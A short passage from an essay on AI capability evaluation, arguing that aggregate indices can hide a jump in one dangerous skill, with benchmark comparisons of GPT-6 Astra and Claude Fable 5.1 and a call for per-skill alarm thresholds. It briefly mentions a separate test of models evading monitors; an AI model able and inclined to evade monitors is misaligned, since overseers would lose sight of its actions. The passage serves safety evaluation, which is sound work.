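A common scale can also hide a single dangerous skill, since safety-relevant abilities don't all rise together. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads the overall ECI with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. When Epoch calculated the index for software engineering alone, the order reversed, with Fable 5.1 at 167 and Astra at 164. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra came fourth overall on CWE-bench but had the best results on flaws in cryptography and the handling of secrets, succeeding in 79.5% of attempts.

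These differences are modest, but a larger one could go unnoticed in an index. If an index gave equal weight to ten skills and a model improved by 30 points on only one, the index would rise by 3 points. Kaplan's separate test of evading monitors sensibly addresses this problem for that skill. Other skills, such as finding software flaws or planning an attack, would need their own alarm levels, each with enough hard tasks to measure a model near that level.
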